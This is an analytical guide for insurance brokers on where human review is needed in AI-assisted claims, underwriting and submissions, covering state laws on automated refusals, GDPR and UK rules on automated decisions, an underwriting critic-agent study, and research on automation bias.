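Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred AI systems, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law applies to reviews both before and after treatment. A medical director who signed 50 refusals without opening a file would clearly break it. But the law sets no minimum time per case, so if a director did open the files, a regulator would have to establish from logs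 or testimony whether the director had considered them.

Several states have since passed laws of the same kind.

| Law | In force from | Main rule on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Automated systems may not make an adverse decision, wholly or partly |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | AI tools may not deny, delay or modify care, and must use the individual patient's information |
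| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal on medical necessity |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each refusal individually, using independent medical judgment |

The wording of these laws matters more than their number. A Nebraska insurer could argue that AI was not the "sole basis" for a denial if a doctor glanced at the output and agreed. Arizona's rule is harder to satisfy that way because it bars the director from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas's "wholly or partly" looks strictest, but it leaves open whether a system has made part of the decision when a doctor reads its summary before refusing.

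All five laws cover decisions based on medical necessity or a similar clinical judgment. Refusing a claim because of a missing billing code may fall outside them, which gives insurers some reason to describe refusals as administrative. Federal law also prevents state rules from applying to Medicare Advantage and to most plans that employers fund themselves. SB 1120 would therefore not govern the nH Predict case, though federal rules for Medicare Advantage separately require a clinician to review refusals based on medical necessity.

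None of the five covers property claims. Denials of those claims fall under older state rules on unfair claims practices, which generally require a reasonable investigation before a refusal but don't specify who or what must carry it out. California's regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation. A 2025 Florida bill would have required a qualified human professional to make every decision to deny an insurance claim, including property claims. The bill failed, but its sponsors brought the idea back for 2026, so a firm that handles Florida claims should check the current position.

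### Notifying a claim and arguing the client's case

For most brokers, then, no statute specifies which parts of claims work need a person. They have to decide for themselves, and the answer differs by task.

If the Ontario bakery's oven catches fire and the owner emails photographs at six in the morning, a model can turn the email into a notice with the policy number, address, time and circumstances. Requiring a broker to review the notice before it is sent could do harm, because policies require prompt notice and the draft might wait all weekend in the broker's queue. It is better for the software to send a plain first notice in the owner's own words and for a broker to check it on the next working day. The broker can then add anything the notice missed, such as spoiled stock or lost income under another section of the policy.

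The notice shouldn't include a guess about the cause or an admission of fault. If the fire also damaged the shop next door, an admission could breach the bakery's liability policy, since many such policies forbid clients to admit fault without the insurer's consent.

A person needs to make any decision not to notify the insurer. A chatbot could easily tell a client, "This is below your deductible, so I wouldn't bother." That sounds helpful, but it has the effect of a refusal, and the insurer never learns of the loss. If the damage later turns out to be worse, the notice may be too late.

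An insurer might accept a claim but offer only $75,000 for $100,000 of destroyed equipment, citing the co-insurance clause. A model can check the calculation, put the correspondence in order and draft a reply. If the clause requires insurance for only 80% of the equipment's value, the correct figure before the deductible is $93,750, which is $18,750 more than the offer. The broker has to read the clause and any endorsements before sending the reply, and should also check each reason it gives, because GPT-5.6 Sol often reached the right decision on a claim while getting one of the underlying questions wrong.

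Advice to accept an offer needs a broker even when the arithmetic is simple, because the owner may have to sign a release that ends the claim. If the owner has a 70% chance of winning the extra $18,750 and would spend $5,000 on an expert valuation, holding out is worth

0.7 × $18,750 − $5,000 = $8,125

on average. The model can do that sum, but the 70% has to come from someone who knows the insurer and the evidence. An owner who can't reopen without ovens may sensibly take the $75,000 today. The broker can also ask for an immediate payment of the undisputed amount, which might remove the dilemma.

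Sometimes the broker shouldn't give this advice at all. If the equipment was underinsured because the broker's letter recommended a $300,000 limit, every dollar the insurer pays reduces what the owner could claim from the broker. The broker should disclose this conflict, suggest independent advice and notify the firm's errors and omissions insurer. An apology drafted by a model in the meantime may count as an admission of liability, which could put the firm's own cover at risk.

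### Settling claims under delegated authority

A broker who settles claims under delegated authority acts for the insurer, and can therefore refuse people in the way Cigna and UnitedHealth did. These are the acts that most need a person, across all of a broker's claims work:

| Act | What a model may prepare | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | A summary of the loss, the relevant clauses and the best argument for paying | Read the file and the wording, decide, and give the reason |
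| Reduction | The calculation and its sources | Check the facts behind the calculation, and be free to pay in full |
| Allegation of fraud | A neutral list of inconsistencies | Seek an explanation, weigh the evidence and decide whether to accuse |
| Advice to accept an offer | A comparison of the offer with the amount claimed | Discuss the client's needs and the effect of a release |

Reductions are the easiest to miss, because a claims system may record them as "settled". A claimant who asks for £4,000 and gets £2,500 has been refused £1,500. Ordinary software can catch this by subtracting the deductible from the amount claimed, comparing the result with the proposed payment, and sending any shortfall to a person.

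Fraud needs special care because most people who trigger an alert may be honest. For example, if 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, a tool that flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 honest claims will flag 16 fraudulent claims and 49 honest ones. About three-quarters of the 65 flagged claimants would have done nothing wrong. If accused of fraud, they can lose the claim and the policy, and find it hard to buy insurance elsewhere.

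Research on extracting facts from claim files doesn't yet solve this problem. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) used invented claims to build a prototype that fills in 36 fields from medical notes, phone transcripts and adjusters' notes. Two clinicians checked its work on 14 of the fields and scored it at least 4 out of 5 in every category. They did not check the fraud risk field. The prototype has to cite evidence for each answer, which helps a reviewer, but Lieberthal and colleagues acknowledge that a coherent answer can still rest on a misreading of its source.

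### Testing recommendations on warranty claims

A firm with delegated authority may buy or build a tool that makes recommendations to its adjusters, the people who assess claims. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, show how to test such a tool and how much the results depend on the test. They used about two million car warranty claims in which a technician had recorded the customer's complaint, the cause of the fault and the repair. The model received the complaint and the cause and had to predict the repair.

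Mo and colleagues further trained a small open model, an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on the warranty claims. They kept its original parameters fixed and trained a small added set, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole model. They compared the result with the original model, the original model with formatting instructions, and a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

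People then scored the answers to 200 claims on a scale from 0 to 1 by how well each matched the recorded repair. A score of 0.8, which allows minor omissions, counted as accurate. Mo and colleagues calculated accuracy only over usable answers, those from which a reader could extract a repair. The last column below counts every unusable answer as a failure.

| Model | Usable answers | Accurate, of usable answers | Accurate, of all 200 claims |
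|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 8.0% | 56.0% | about 4.5% |
| DeepSeek with formatting instructions | 29.5% | 64.4% | about 19% |
| Qwen with formatting instructions | 97.5% | 62.1% | about 60.5% |
| DeepSeek trained on warranty claims | 100% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

The trained model clearly did best, though with 200 claims, chance alone could move its score by about five points either way. It reached 92.0% on claims with clear, consistent records, but adjusters also handle messy claims and probably need more help with those. All of these models are small, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the gap between training and prompting may now be narrower.

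Human scoring is slow, so Mo and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o mini, grade answers. It scored 81 of 1,500 test claims (5.4%) below 0.8, while the human scorers had put 18.5% of their 200 below that mark. The two samples may differ in difficulty, but the model may also have graded leniently. The researchers read the 81 low-scoring answers and found many of them acceptable. That check couldn't reveal wrong answers that the model had scored highly. A firm that uses one model to grade another should have people read some of the passing answers as well as the failing ones.

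A high score also means only that the model predicted what the garage did. If garages routinely replace air-conditioning compressors that they could repair, a model that recommends replacement will look accurate. Mo and colleagues deliberately kept the model from addressing the separate question of whether the warranty covers the compressor. They didn't measure whether adjusters decide faster or better with the tool, which would take an experiment with adjusters.

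### Paying automatically and refusing automatically

Many firms would like software to pay simple claims without a person, and for small sums that is often sensible. Imagine a broker with delegated authority for phone and luggage claims. A review costs £15, 3% of claims shouldn't be paid, and a reviewer catches two-thirds of those. Reviewing a claim saves money only if

claim value × 0.03 × ⅔ > £15

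which means a claim above £750. Below that, the reviews cost more than the wrong payments they prevent, and honest claimants would wait longer for their money.

The same calculation doesn't justify automatic refusal, because the customer benefits when a review stops a wrong refusal, while the insurer has to pay the claim. The insurer, which ultimately pays for the reviewer, saves money only when a review stops a wrong payment. A firm that judges reviews by their effect on its own budget will therefore review too few refusals, even if nobody there means any harm.

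Wrong refusals are also harder to discover than wrong payments, which an audit can find. If only 5% of people appeal, as Cigna estimated for PxDx, 1,000 wrong refusals produce about 50 appeals, and the other 950 look like correct decisions in the firm's records.

Wrong payments do harm, however. They raise other customers' premiums, and in health care they can reward a treatment that does the patient no good. An insurer may also withdraw delegated authority from a broker who pays claims carelessly. Muney's point about administrative cost is fair, but it supports paying small claims without review much better than it supports refusing them without review.

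Some refusals depend on facts that ordinary software can check, such as a duplicate claim or a policy that ended before the loss. ProPublica reports that Medicare and Medicaid automatically block wrongly coded claims but do not automatically deny claims on medical grounds. A broker could let software return a duplicate claim with an explanation and a phone number. A person should quickly check a lapsed policy, because the customer may have paid and the firm may have credited the money to the wrong account.

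Automatic payment still needs some checks, because people will learn where the limit is. If fraud in claims just under £750 raises the share that shouldn't be paid from 3% to 10%, reviews become worthwhile above £225. The firm will notice the change only if someone keeps reviewing a random sample of the small claims it pays.

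## Underwriting support: a system that criticises its own recommendation before a person decides

A broker's submission goes to an underwriter, who decides for the insurer whether to offer cover, on what terms and at what price. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a system that drafts this decision and has a second AI agent criticise the draft before the underwriter sees it. The system is designed for insurers, but a broker with delegated authority makes the same decisions, and any broker could use a similar critic on its own drafts.

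### From the submission to the underwriter's decision

Both agents run on one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with different instructions. Anthropic has since released stronger models. A case goes through these steps:

1. Software collects the application, inspection reports, financial statements and the client's history with the insurer.
2. It searches the insurer's underwriting manual, which sets out the risks the insurer accepts and on what conditions, and adds the closest passages to the prompt.
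3. The first agent lists the risk factors, checks them against the manual and works out a preliminary premium. It recommends binding, declining or referring the case, cites a source for each fact and flags anything missing or unclear.
4. The critic receives the draft and the reasoning behind it. Its instructions are to check every stated fact against the submission, look for breaches of the manual and invent at least one hypothetical event to test the decision. It returns a numbered list of problems, graded by severity.
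5. The first agent revises its draft. Roy and Singh allow only one round, to save time.
6. If the two agents' outputs fail to converge, or the case is too uncertain, the system passes it to a person.
7. The underwriter sees the recommendation with its evidence, can question it through a chat window, and accepts, changes or overrides it. A log records the analysis and the outcome.

Neither agent can bind cover, because their tools can only read data and the output form has no field for a binding action. These restrictions are much firmer than an instruction in a prompt. In 25 cases designed to elicit suggestions beyond its authority, the first agent made such suggestions in 7 without the critic and in none with it.

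In one test case, a restaurant's application said it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The first agent missed this and recommended cover at standard restaurant rates. The critic compared the two documents, and the revised recommendation made cover conditional on resolving the discrepancy.

### Results on 500 cases

Roy and Singh took 500 cases from a collection of about 1,000 underwriting conversations compiled by the company Snorkel AI. Experienced commercial underwriters agreed on the right decision for each case, and a senior reviewer settled any disagreements. Experts also reviewed the system's outputs and classified the errors. The paper doesn't state how many experts there were, or whether the experts knew which version of the system had produced each output, which could have influenced what they counted as a hallucination, meaning a claim without support in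 the file.

| Measure | First agent alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation matches the experts' decision | 92% | 96% |
| The same, in 100 simple cases | 98% | 99% |
| The same, in 250 medium cases | 93% | 97% |
| The same, in 150 complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Cases with a hallucination | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Key risk factors found | 88% | 95% |
| Risky cases wrongly recommended for binding | 18 | 5 |
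| Contradictions noticed in 30 altered files | 13 | 27 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

The third comparison was a manual process, which took about two hours a case. The critic adds $0.26 to the cost of running the model, so avoiding one bad risk would pay for many critiques. It helped most in complex cases and hardly at all in simple ones.

It also seems to have spoiled some good recommendations. Wrong recommendations fell from about 40 to 20, and Roy and Singh report a p-value of 0.003 on McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one version was right and the other wrong. If the critic fixed 30 cases and spoiled 10, the test statistic is

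(|30 − 10| − 1)² ÷ (30 + 10) ≈ 9.0

which gives a p-value of about 0.003. The paper doesn't report the two counts, so this is only an estimate, but an insurer testing a critic should record both.

Some of the figures are a little odd. For instance, 11.3% of 500 cases would be 56.5 cases. Roy and Singh describe their results as an upper bound on performance in practice, because the cases were curated and real submissions are messier.

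A bigger gap is that the accuracy figures measure only the recommendations, but the insurer's results depend on what underwriters do with them. Underwriters spent 5 to 10 minutes reviewing each one. If 20 recommendations in 500 are wrong, an underwriter has only those few minutes to find the problem in a case that would otherwise have taken two hours to work through. Roy and Singh include how often underwriters override recommendations among their metrics but give no figure for it. They acknowledge that underwriters may rely on the system too much and suggest periodic audits that compare how often underwriters accept its recommendations with how often those are right.

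### What a critic built on the same model can miss

Roy and Singh found that even with the critic, the system missed a subtle risk or condition in about 2% of cases. In one case, a daycare on the premises should have triggered a special underwriting rule, but neither agent fully recognised this.

The two agents have the same training, read the same submission and draw on the same manual. If the search fails to fetch the section on daycares, the critic checks the draft against passages that don't mention daycares, and the draft looks compliant. Roy and Singh don't say whether this happened.

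The critic also treats the information in the file as correct. In another example, an inspection report on a 1970 apartment building described the original wiring as possibly knob-and-tube. The critic flagged the wiring's age, and the revised recommendation required an upgrade within a year. But American builders had largely abandoned knob-and-tube wiring decades before 1970, and the usual concern in buildings of that age is aluminium wiring. An underwriter who knows old buildings might have called the inspector to check.

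Adding more critics of the same kind probably wouldn't help much. The critic found 87% of the genuine problems, so it would miss 13 in 100. A second copy would probably miss most of the same 13, whereas a critic that made independent mistakes would miss only 13% of them, or about two. Roy and Singh also set the critic's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so it would give nearly the same answer each time.

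A different model, or a person who hasn't read the draft, has a better chance of finding something new. Roy and Singh tested neither as a critic. They also didn't compare the critic with simply telling the first agent to check its own work, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from having an adversary.

Roy and Singh cite a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which found that language models rarely correct their own mistakes without reliable feedback. This critic has some reliable feedback because it can compare the draft with the documents. It should therefore be good at finding an invented alarm or a contradictory menu, but poor at finding a fact that appears in none of the documents.

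### The broker's submission and the duty of fair presentation

The broker is largely responsible for facts missing from all the documents, because the broker wrote the submission. If the broker uses a model to draft it, the model can leave out a fact or make one up, and the client bears much of the consequence.

A business's duty of fair presentation under the UK's *Insurance Act 2015* has three parts:

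- It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer to ask further questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision about whether to take the risk and on what terms.
- The disclosure must be reasonably clear and accessible.
- Material statements of fact must be substantially correct, and statements of expectation or belief must be in good faith.

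The business must make a reasonable search for the information, according to the explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*. Consumers have a lighter duty. They must take reasonable care to answer the insurer's questions fully and accurately, as CILA's *The Duty of Fair Presentation* (2024) explains.

The *Insurance Act 2015* requires a clear presentation to the insurer, partly to prevent "data dumps" of undigested information, so a broker worried about omissions can't safely send everything. According to the Act's notes, an overly brief or cryptic presentation is not expected to meet the requirement either. A model is very useful here because it can turn 300 pages of surveys and emails into four clear ones, but it can also leave out a detail such as a small fire in 2022.

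The broker may well know about that fire. The Act generally treats what a client's broker knows about the risk as the client's knowledge, except for some confidential information the broker learned from other people. So if a restaurant owner mentions the fire to the broker on the phone and the model leaves it out of the submission, the owner has probably still breached the duty. The owner might have a claim against the broker.

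Invented facts are just as dangerous. Roy and Singh describe a hallucinated claim that a property had a monitored alarm, which the submission didn't mention. Suppose a broker's model adds the same claim to a submission for a British restaurant. The insurer charges £6,000, and the restaurant later has a £200,000 fire. The insurer has a remedy only if it can show that it would have acted differently if it had known there was no alarm.

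| Without the alarm, the insurer would have | Result, if the error was neither deliberate nor reckless |
|---|---|
| Offered the same policy at the same price | Pays £200,000 |
| Charged £8,000 | Pays £200,000 × 6,000 ÷ 8,000 = £150,000 |
| Required the restaurant to install an alarm | May treat the policy as if it contained that requirement |
| Refused to insure the restaurant | May refuse the whole claim, but must return the premium |

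The reduction for a higher premium doesn't depend on any link between the alarm and the loss. If a pipe burst and flooded the kitchen, the insurer could still cut the payment by a quarter.

If the breach was deliberate or reckless, the insurer may refuse every claim and keep the premium. Under the Act, a breach is reckless if the insured didn't care whether it was presenting the risk fairly. An insurer might argue that an owner who approved a machine-written submission without reading it didn't care. The insurer would have to prove this, and an owner who trusted a broker to get the details right has a reasonable answer.

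Insurers and businesses can also agree to different terms, within limits, according to Kennedys' *The Insurance Act 2015*. A broker should check whether the policy contains such terms before telling a client what an honest mistake would cost.

Both the client and the broker therefore need to confirm the facts before the submission goes out. Only the client knows whether the alarm exists. The broker knows what the client said on the phone and which facts insurers care about, which the client often doesn't. It is better to send the client a short list of the statements that matter, such as "The premises have a monitored alarm" and "There have been no fires in the past five years", and ask for a yes or no to each. A request to "check the attached 12 pages" encourages a cursory review.

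A critic like Roy and Singh's would help with the first half of this work. It could compare each statement in the draft with the client's file and mark any without a source, so the broker could ask specifically about the alarm. It could also find the 2022 fire if a transcript mentions it. The broker would still have to ask about anything nobody has mentioned, as with the bakery's delivery van.

These checks should continue after the submission goes out. The *Insurance Act 2015*'s notes on section 7 explain that the presentation includes all the information the insurer receives before the contract begins. A correction sent before then can put an error right. But if the underwriter asks whether the restaurant serves alcohol and a model drafts the reply, that reply needs the same check as the submission. The duty applies again when the restaurant changes its policy mid-year, but only to changes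 in the risk that are relevant to the amendment.

### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

A broker's summary can also affect whether an individual gets insurance. Apart from the EU AI Act, the main European limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it much less safe for firms to assume that they can avoid this rule by having a person make the final decision.

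The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a negative report on her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described the method in broad terms but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

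The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay. The German court had found that a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant.

The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its method, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know the method. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score was produced. Automated decisions of this kind are unlawful in the EU unless they're necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In a later case, the court required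 firms to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, according to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026).

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the SCHUFA ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. That makes the ruling harder to apply to other tools, and the conclusions below about brokers are inferences.

A broker in the EU might use a model to summarise each client's risk for insurers. If the client is a limited company and the summary describes its factory, Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply, because the GDPR protects individuals. It could apply if the client is a self-employed roofer and the summary covers his past claims and an old bankruptcy.

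A summary that only restates those facts is probably not a decision. If the model adds "high risk, likely to claim again", it has evaluated the roofer, much as SCHUFA evaluated borrowers. Whether the rating is a decision would depend on what underwriters do with it. If they turn away nearly everyone the model rates as high risk, the broker is in roughly SCHUFA's position and may have to justify and explain the rating. If they read the file and often disagree with the rating, the broker has a good argument that the insurer decides. A broker that doesn't need a rating can avoid most of this problem by leaving it out.

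The same reasoning applies to an insurer that uses a system like Roy and Singh's. In the cash-online opinion piece *Der teuerste Satz des Jahres lautet*, a data protection consultant argues that when a person adopts an AI's suggestion in 99 of 100 cases, the decision is human only in form. A high acceptance rate is a warning sign, but its meaning depends on the tool's accuracy. If a tool is right 99% of the time, a careful underwriter will accept about 99% of its recommendations. If it is right 96% of the time, 20 of 500 recommendations are wrong. An underwriter who accepts 99% of the 500 changes only five, so at least 15 wrong recommendations get through.

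Regulators enforce Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud (Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026). Uber has appealed.

### The UK's rules on meaningful human involvement

Since February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, British law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

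The UK now generally permits significant automated decisions, provided the firm tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health data, which matters to brokers who arrange travel or life insurance for people with medical conditions. A fully automated decision based on such information needs either the person's explicit consent or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest.

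*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, lists providing or denying insurance among the things that can make a decision significant. To be meaningfully involved, a person should review the decision before it takes effect, take the relevant data into account, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result. This should happen for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

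Under this guidance, reviewing a sample of automated decisions doesn't make the unreviewed ones human. Suppose a broker with delegated authority lets software accept or refuse 1,000 individual applicants a month, and a person checks 50 of the decisions before they go out. The other 950 are solely automated and need the legal safeguards. One of those safeguards is offering every refused applicant a review afterwards, but the original decision still counts as automated.

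An underwriter who spends 5 to 10 minutes on a recommendation, with the evidence on screen and real power to override it, could well satisfy the ICO's test, but one who clicks "accept" after five seconds would not. The system's design is the same in both cases, so a firm needs records of what its reviewers do. The ICO also expects firms to record how a person was involved.

It is less clear whether a British broker's summary could itself count as the decision. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but they don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. The ICO's guidance is still a draft. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow, shaped partly by evidence on AI agents that the ICO began collecting in October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

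### Underwriters who price the same risk differently

Laws that call for human involvement are based on the assumption that it improves the decision. We can't tell from Roy and Singh's test whether it does, because the test treated the experts' agreed decision as the right answer, which gave the manual process 100% accuracy by definition. Elsewhere the paper gives the human benchmark for complex cases as 98%, without explaining the difference. A fairer comparison would have individual underwriters decide alone and then score them against the group.

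Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein report something close to this in their book *Noise* (2021). At a large insurance company, executives wrote descriptions of realistic cases, and underwriters priced the same cases independently. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. The executives expected a difference of about 10%. The median was 55%. If one underwriter asked for $9,500, for example, another might ask for $16,700:

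(16,700 − 9,500) ÷ 13,100 ≈ 0.55

In half of the pairs, the gap was even wider. The company's claims adjusters, who estimated the cost of claims, had a median difference of 43%. Kahneman and colleagues call this kind of exercise a noise audit. Noise is scatter among judgments that should agree, while bias is an error that tends in one direction. They combine in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

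Suppose the right premium is £10,000. Half of an insurer's underwriters quote £7,250 and the other half quote £12,750. Their bias is zero and their noise is £2,750, so the mean squared error is about 7.6 million. A model that always produces a price of £8,000 has a bias of £2,000 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 4 million. The model does better by this measure, although its price is always too low.

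Underwriters' errors mostly don't cancel out in a competitive market. Brokers take the £7,250 quotes and decline the £12,750 ones, so the insurer ends up with the underpriced policies. For the broker's client, noise is a good reason to get more than one quote.

The audit measured disagreement rather than error, because nobody knew the right premiums. It covered one company, well before current models existed, and didn't test whether a model would be more consistent. A model may give similar answers each time it reads one submission, but quite different answers when another broker describes the same restaurant in other words. Roy and Singh scored recommendations to bind, decline or refer, and people may agree more on those than on prices.

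Even so, the audit badly weakens the argument that a person should set the price because experienced underwriters know what a risk is worth. If they did, they would agree with each other much more. The other reasons for involving a person are largely unaffected. An underwriter can ring the restaurant and ask about the bar, and a refused client can argue with someone who can change the decision.

This suggests using people to find and test the facts, and relying on them less to turn agreed facts into a number. If an insurer wants an underwriter's view of the price, it should get that view before showing the underwriter the model's price. Averaging two independent judgments with equal noise reduces the noise by 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%. If underwriters see the model's figure first, their prices will probably move closer together, but some of that agreement will come from copying the same number.

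Noise also makes the remedies for an unfair presentation less predictable. The insurer reduced the restaurant's fire claim to £150,000 because it would have charged a premium of £8,000 without an alarm. If another of its underwriters would have charged £10,000, the claim would have fallen to £120,000. A broker disputing the reduction should ask for the insurer's pricing rules from that time and for quotes it gave to similar restaurants, because one underwriter's recollection of what they would have charged is weak evidence.

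## Experiments on professionals who review automated recommendations

An underwriter who sees a model's price before forming a view may copy it, and a broker who reads a well-written draft may approve it without noticing a missing exclusion. Experiments can measure how often this happens, but very few have involved insurance. None appears to have measured how many brokers, underwriters or claims handlers catch errors planted in a model's output. Most of the evidence comes from doctors, and some from recruiters and bank staff.

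### Insurance agents and loan underwriters

*Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2020) is the study closest to a broker's work. It covers about 800 agents who helped American retirees choose Medicare Advantage plans by phone. In 2015 the agents relied mostly on their own judgement. By 2017 their software showed them by default how well each plan suited the client, as estimated by a prediction tool rather than a language model.

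In 2015 the average client chose a plan that cost $1,260 more than the best financial option. Premiums counted six to seven times as much as expected out-of-pocket costs, although a dollar of either costs the client the same. In 2017 the two counted almost equally. Choices were $278 better on average, calls were about a fifth shorter, and the weakest agents improved most.

The tool left out which doctors each plan covered, and the agents kept giving doctor networks about as much weight as before, which is decent evidence that they didn't follow the tool blindly. It doesn't show that they caught the tool's mistakes, because the researchers didn't plant any. The study also compares one year with another and has no comparison group of agents who lacked the tool in 2017. All four authors owned stakes in Picwell, which supplied the tool.

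Liu (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services*, analysed a randomised experiment covering about 11,000 agents at a large Chinese agency over three months in 2021. All of the agents could see how consumers had responded to advertisements on the social network WeChat, but only a randomly chosen group also saw an AI estimate of how likely each consumer was to buy. The agents in that group sold 14% more, measured by premium, and earned 16% more commission, but they also collected less information about their clients' risks and brought in riskier clients.

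Even accurate estimates could have caused this, because they drew the agents' attention to sales and away from a task that the tool didn't cover. If a brokerage's model produces proposals very quickly, its brokers may similarly stop asking whether the bakery has started making deliveries. Reviewing the proposals wouldn't fix that, because each one could be accurate about everything in the file.

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in which car loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than those underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones, which weakens the case for automating easy cases and sending hard ones to a person. However, the experiment didn't test people who review an algorithm's decisions, and a car loan probably depends less than a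 commercial policy on facts that someone has to ask for.

The evidence on claims handlers is mostly opinion. TechSpot reports that 98% of claims adjusters' reviews mentioning AI on the employer-rating site Glassdoor were negative. People who review their employers are not a random sample, and adjusters who dislike a tool may still approve its output to get through their work. In Financial Reporter, the indemnity insurer BareRock predicts that financial advisers will check AI meeting notes less as the tools improve. It describes a note that recorded a client as having suicidal thoughts after the client half-joked about going to Dignitas, the Swiss assisted-dying organisation. The adviser understood the remark but could correct the note only by reading it.

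The medical trials below apply partly to broking. Doctors, like brokers, are trained, personally accountable and used to reading text about someone's situation. But a written medical case usually contains the facts needed to solve it, while a broker's file may lack an essential one. Brokers can also check many answers against the policy wording. Researchers often put errors in a third or a half of cases, far more than a brokerage should see, so that a small trial can detect an effect. The trials are therefore more useful for identifying what increases over-reliance than for estimating how common it would be in a brokerage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the extent of over-reliance seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

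### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial of doctors' over-reliance on ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. In summer 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's ordinary recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional.

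Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

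The average understates the damage, because half of the cases contained no errors. If the doctors did equally well on those, the drop on the flawed cases was about

14.0 ÷ 0.5 = 28 points

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better without it. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since, but that matters less than it would in a test of accuracy, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but a doctor might still miss the ones that remain.

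Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
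|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists, divided by experience, performed almost identically when the advice was correct and differed clearly only when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases in which the advice was wrong. A brokerage that has junior staff check drafts because the drafts usually look fine would have the same trouble seeing the difference between junior and senior reviewers.

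In newer trials, any mistakes are the AI's own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw a model's answer with links to its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. The model was Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which is much less capable than current models.

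After seeing the model's answers, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, and accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

Trusting an answer with good sources was reasonable, because the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors thought a source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. The doctors judged the sources themselves, so some may have been generous to a source because they already found the answer convincing. The study also used only 48 cases. Still, the finding is worrying for policy tools, which can cite a genuine clause in support of a wrong answer.

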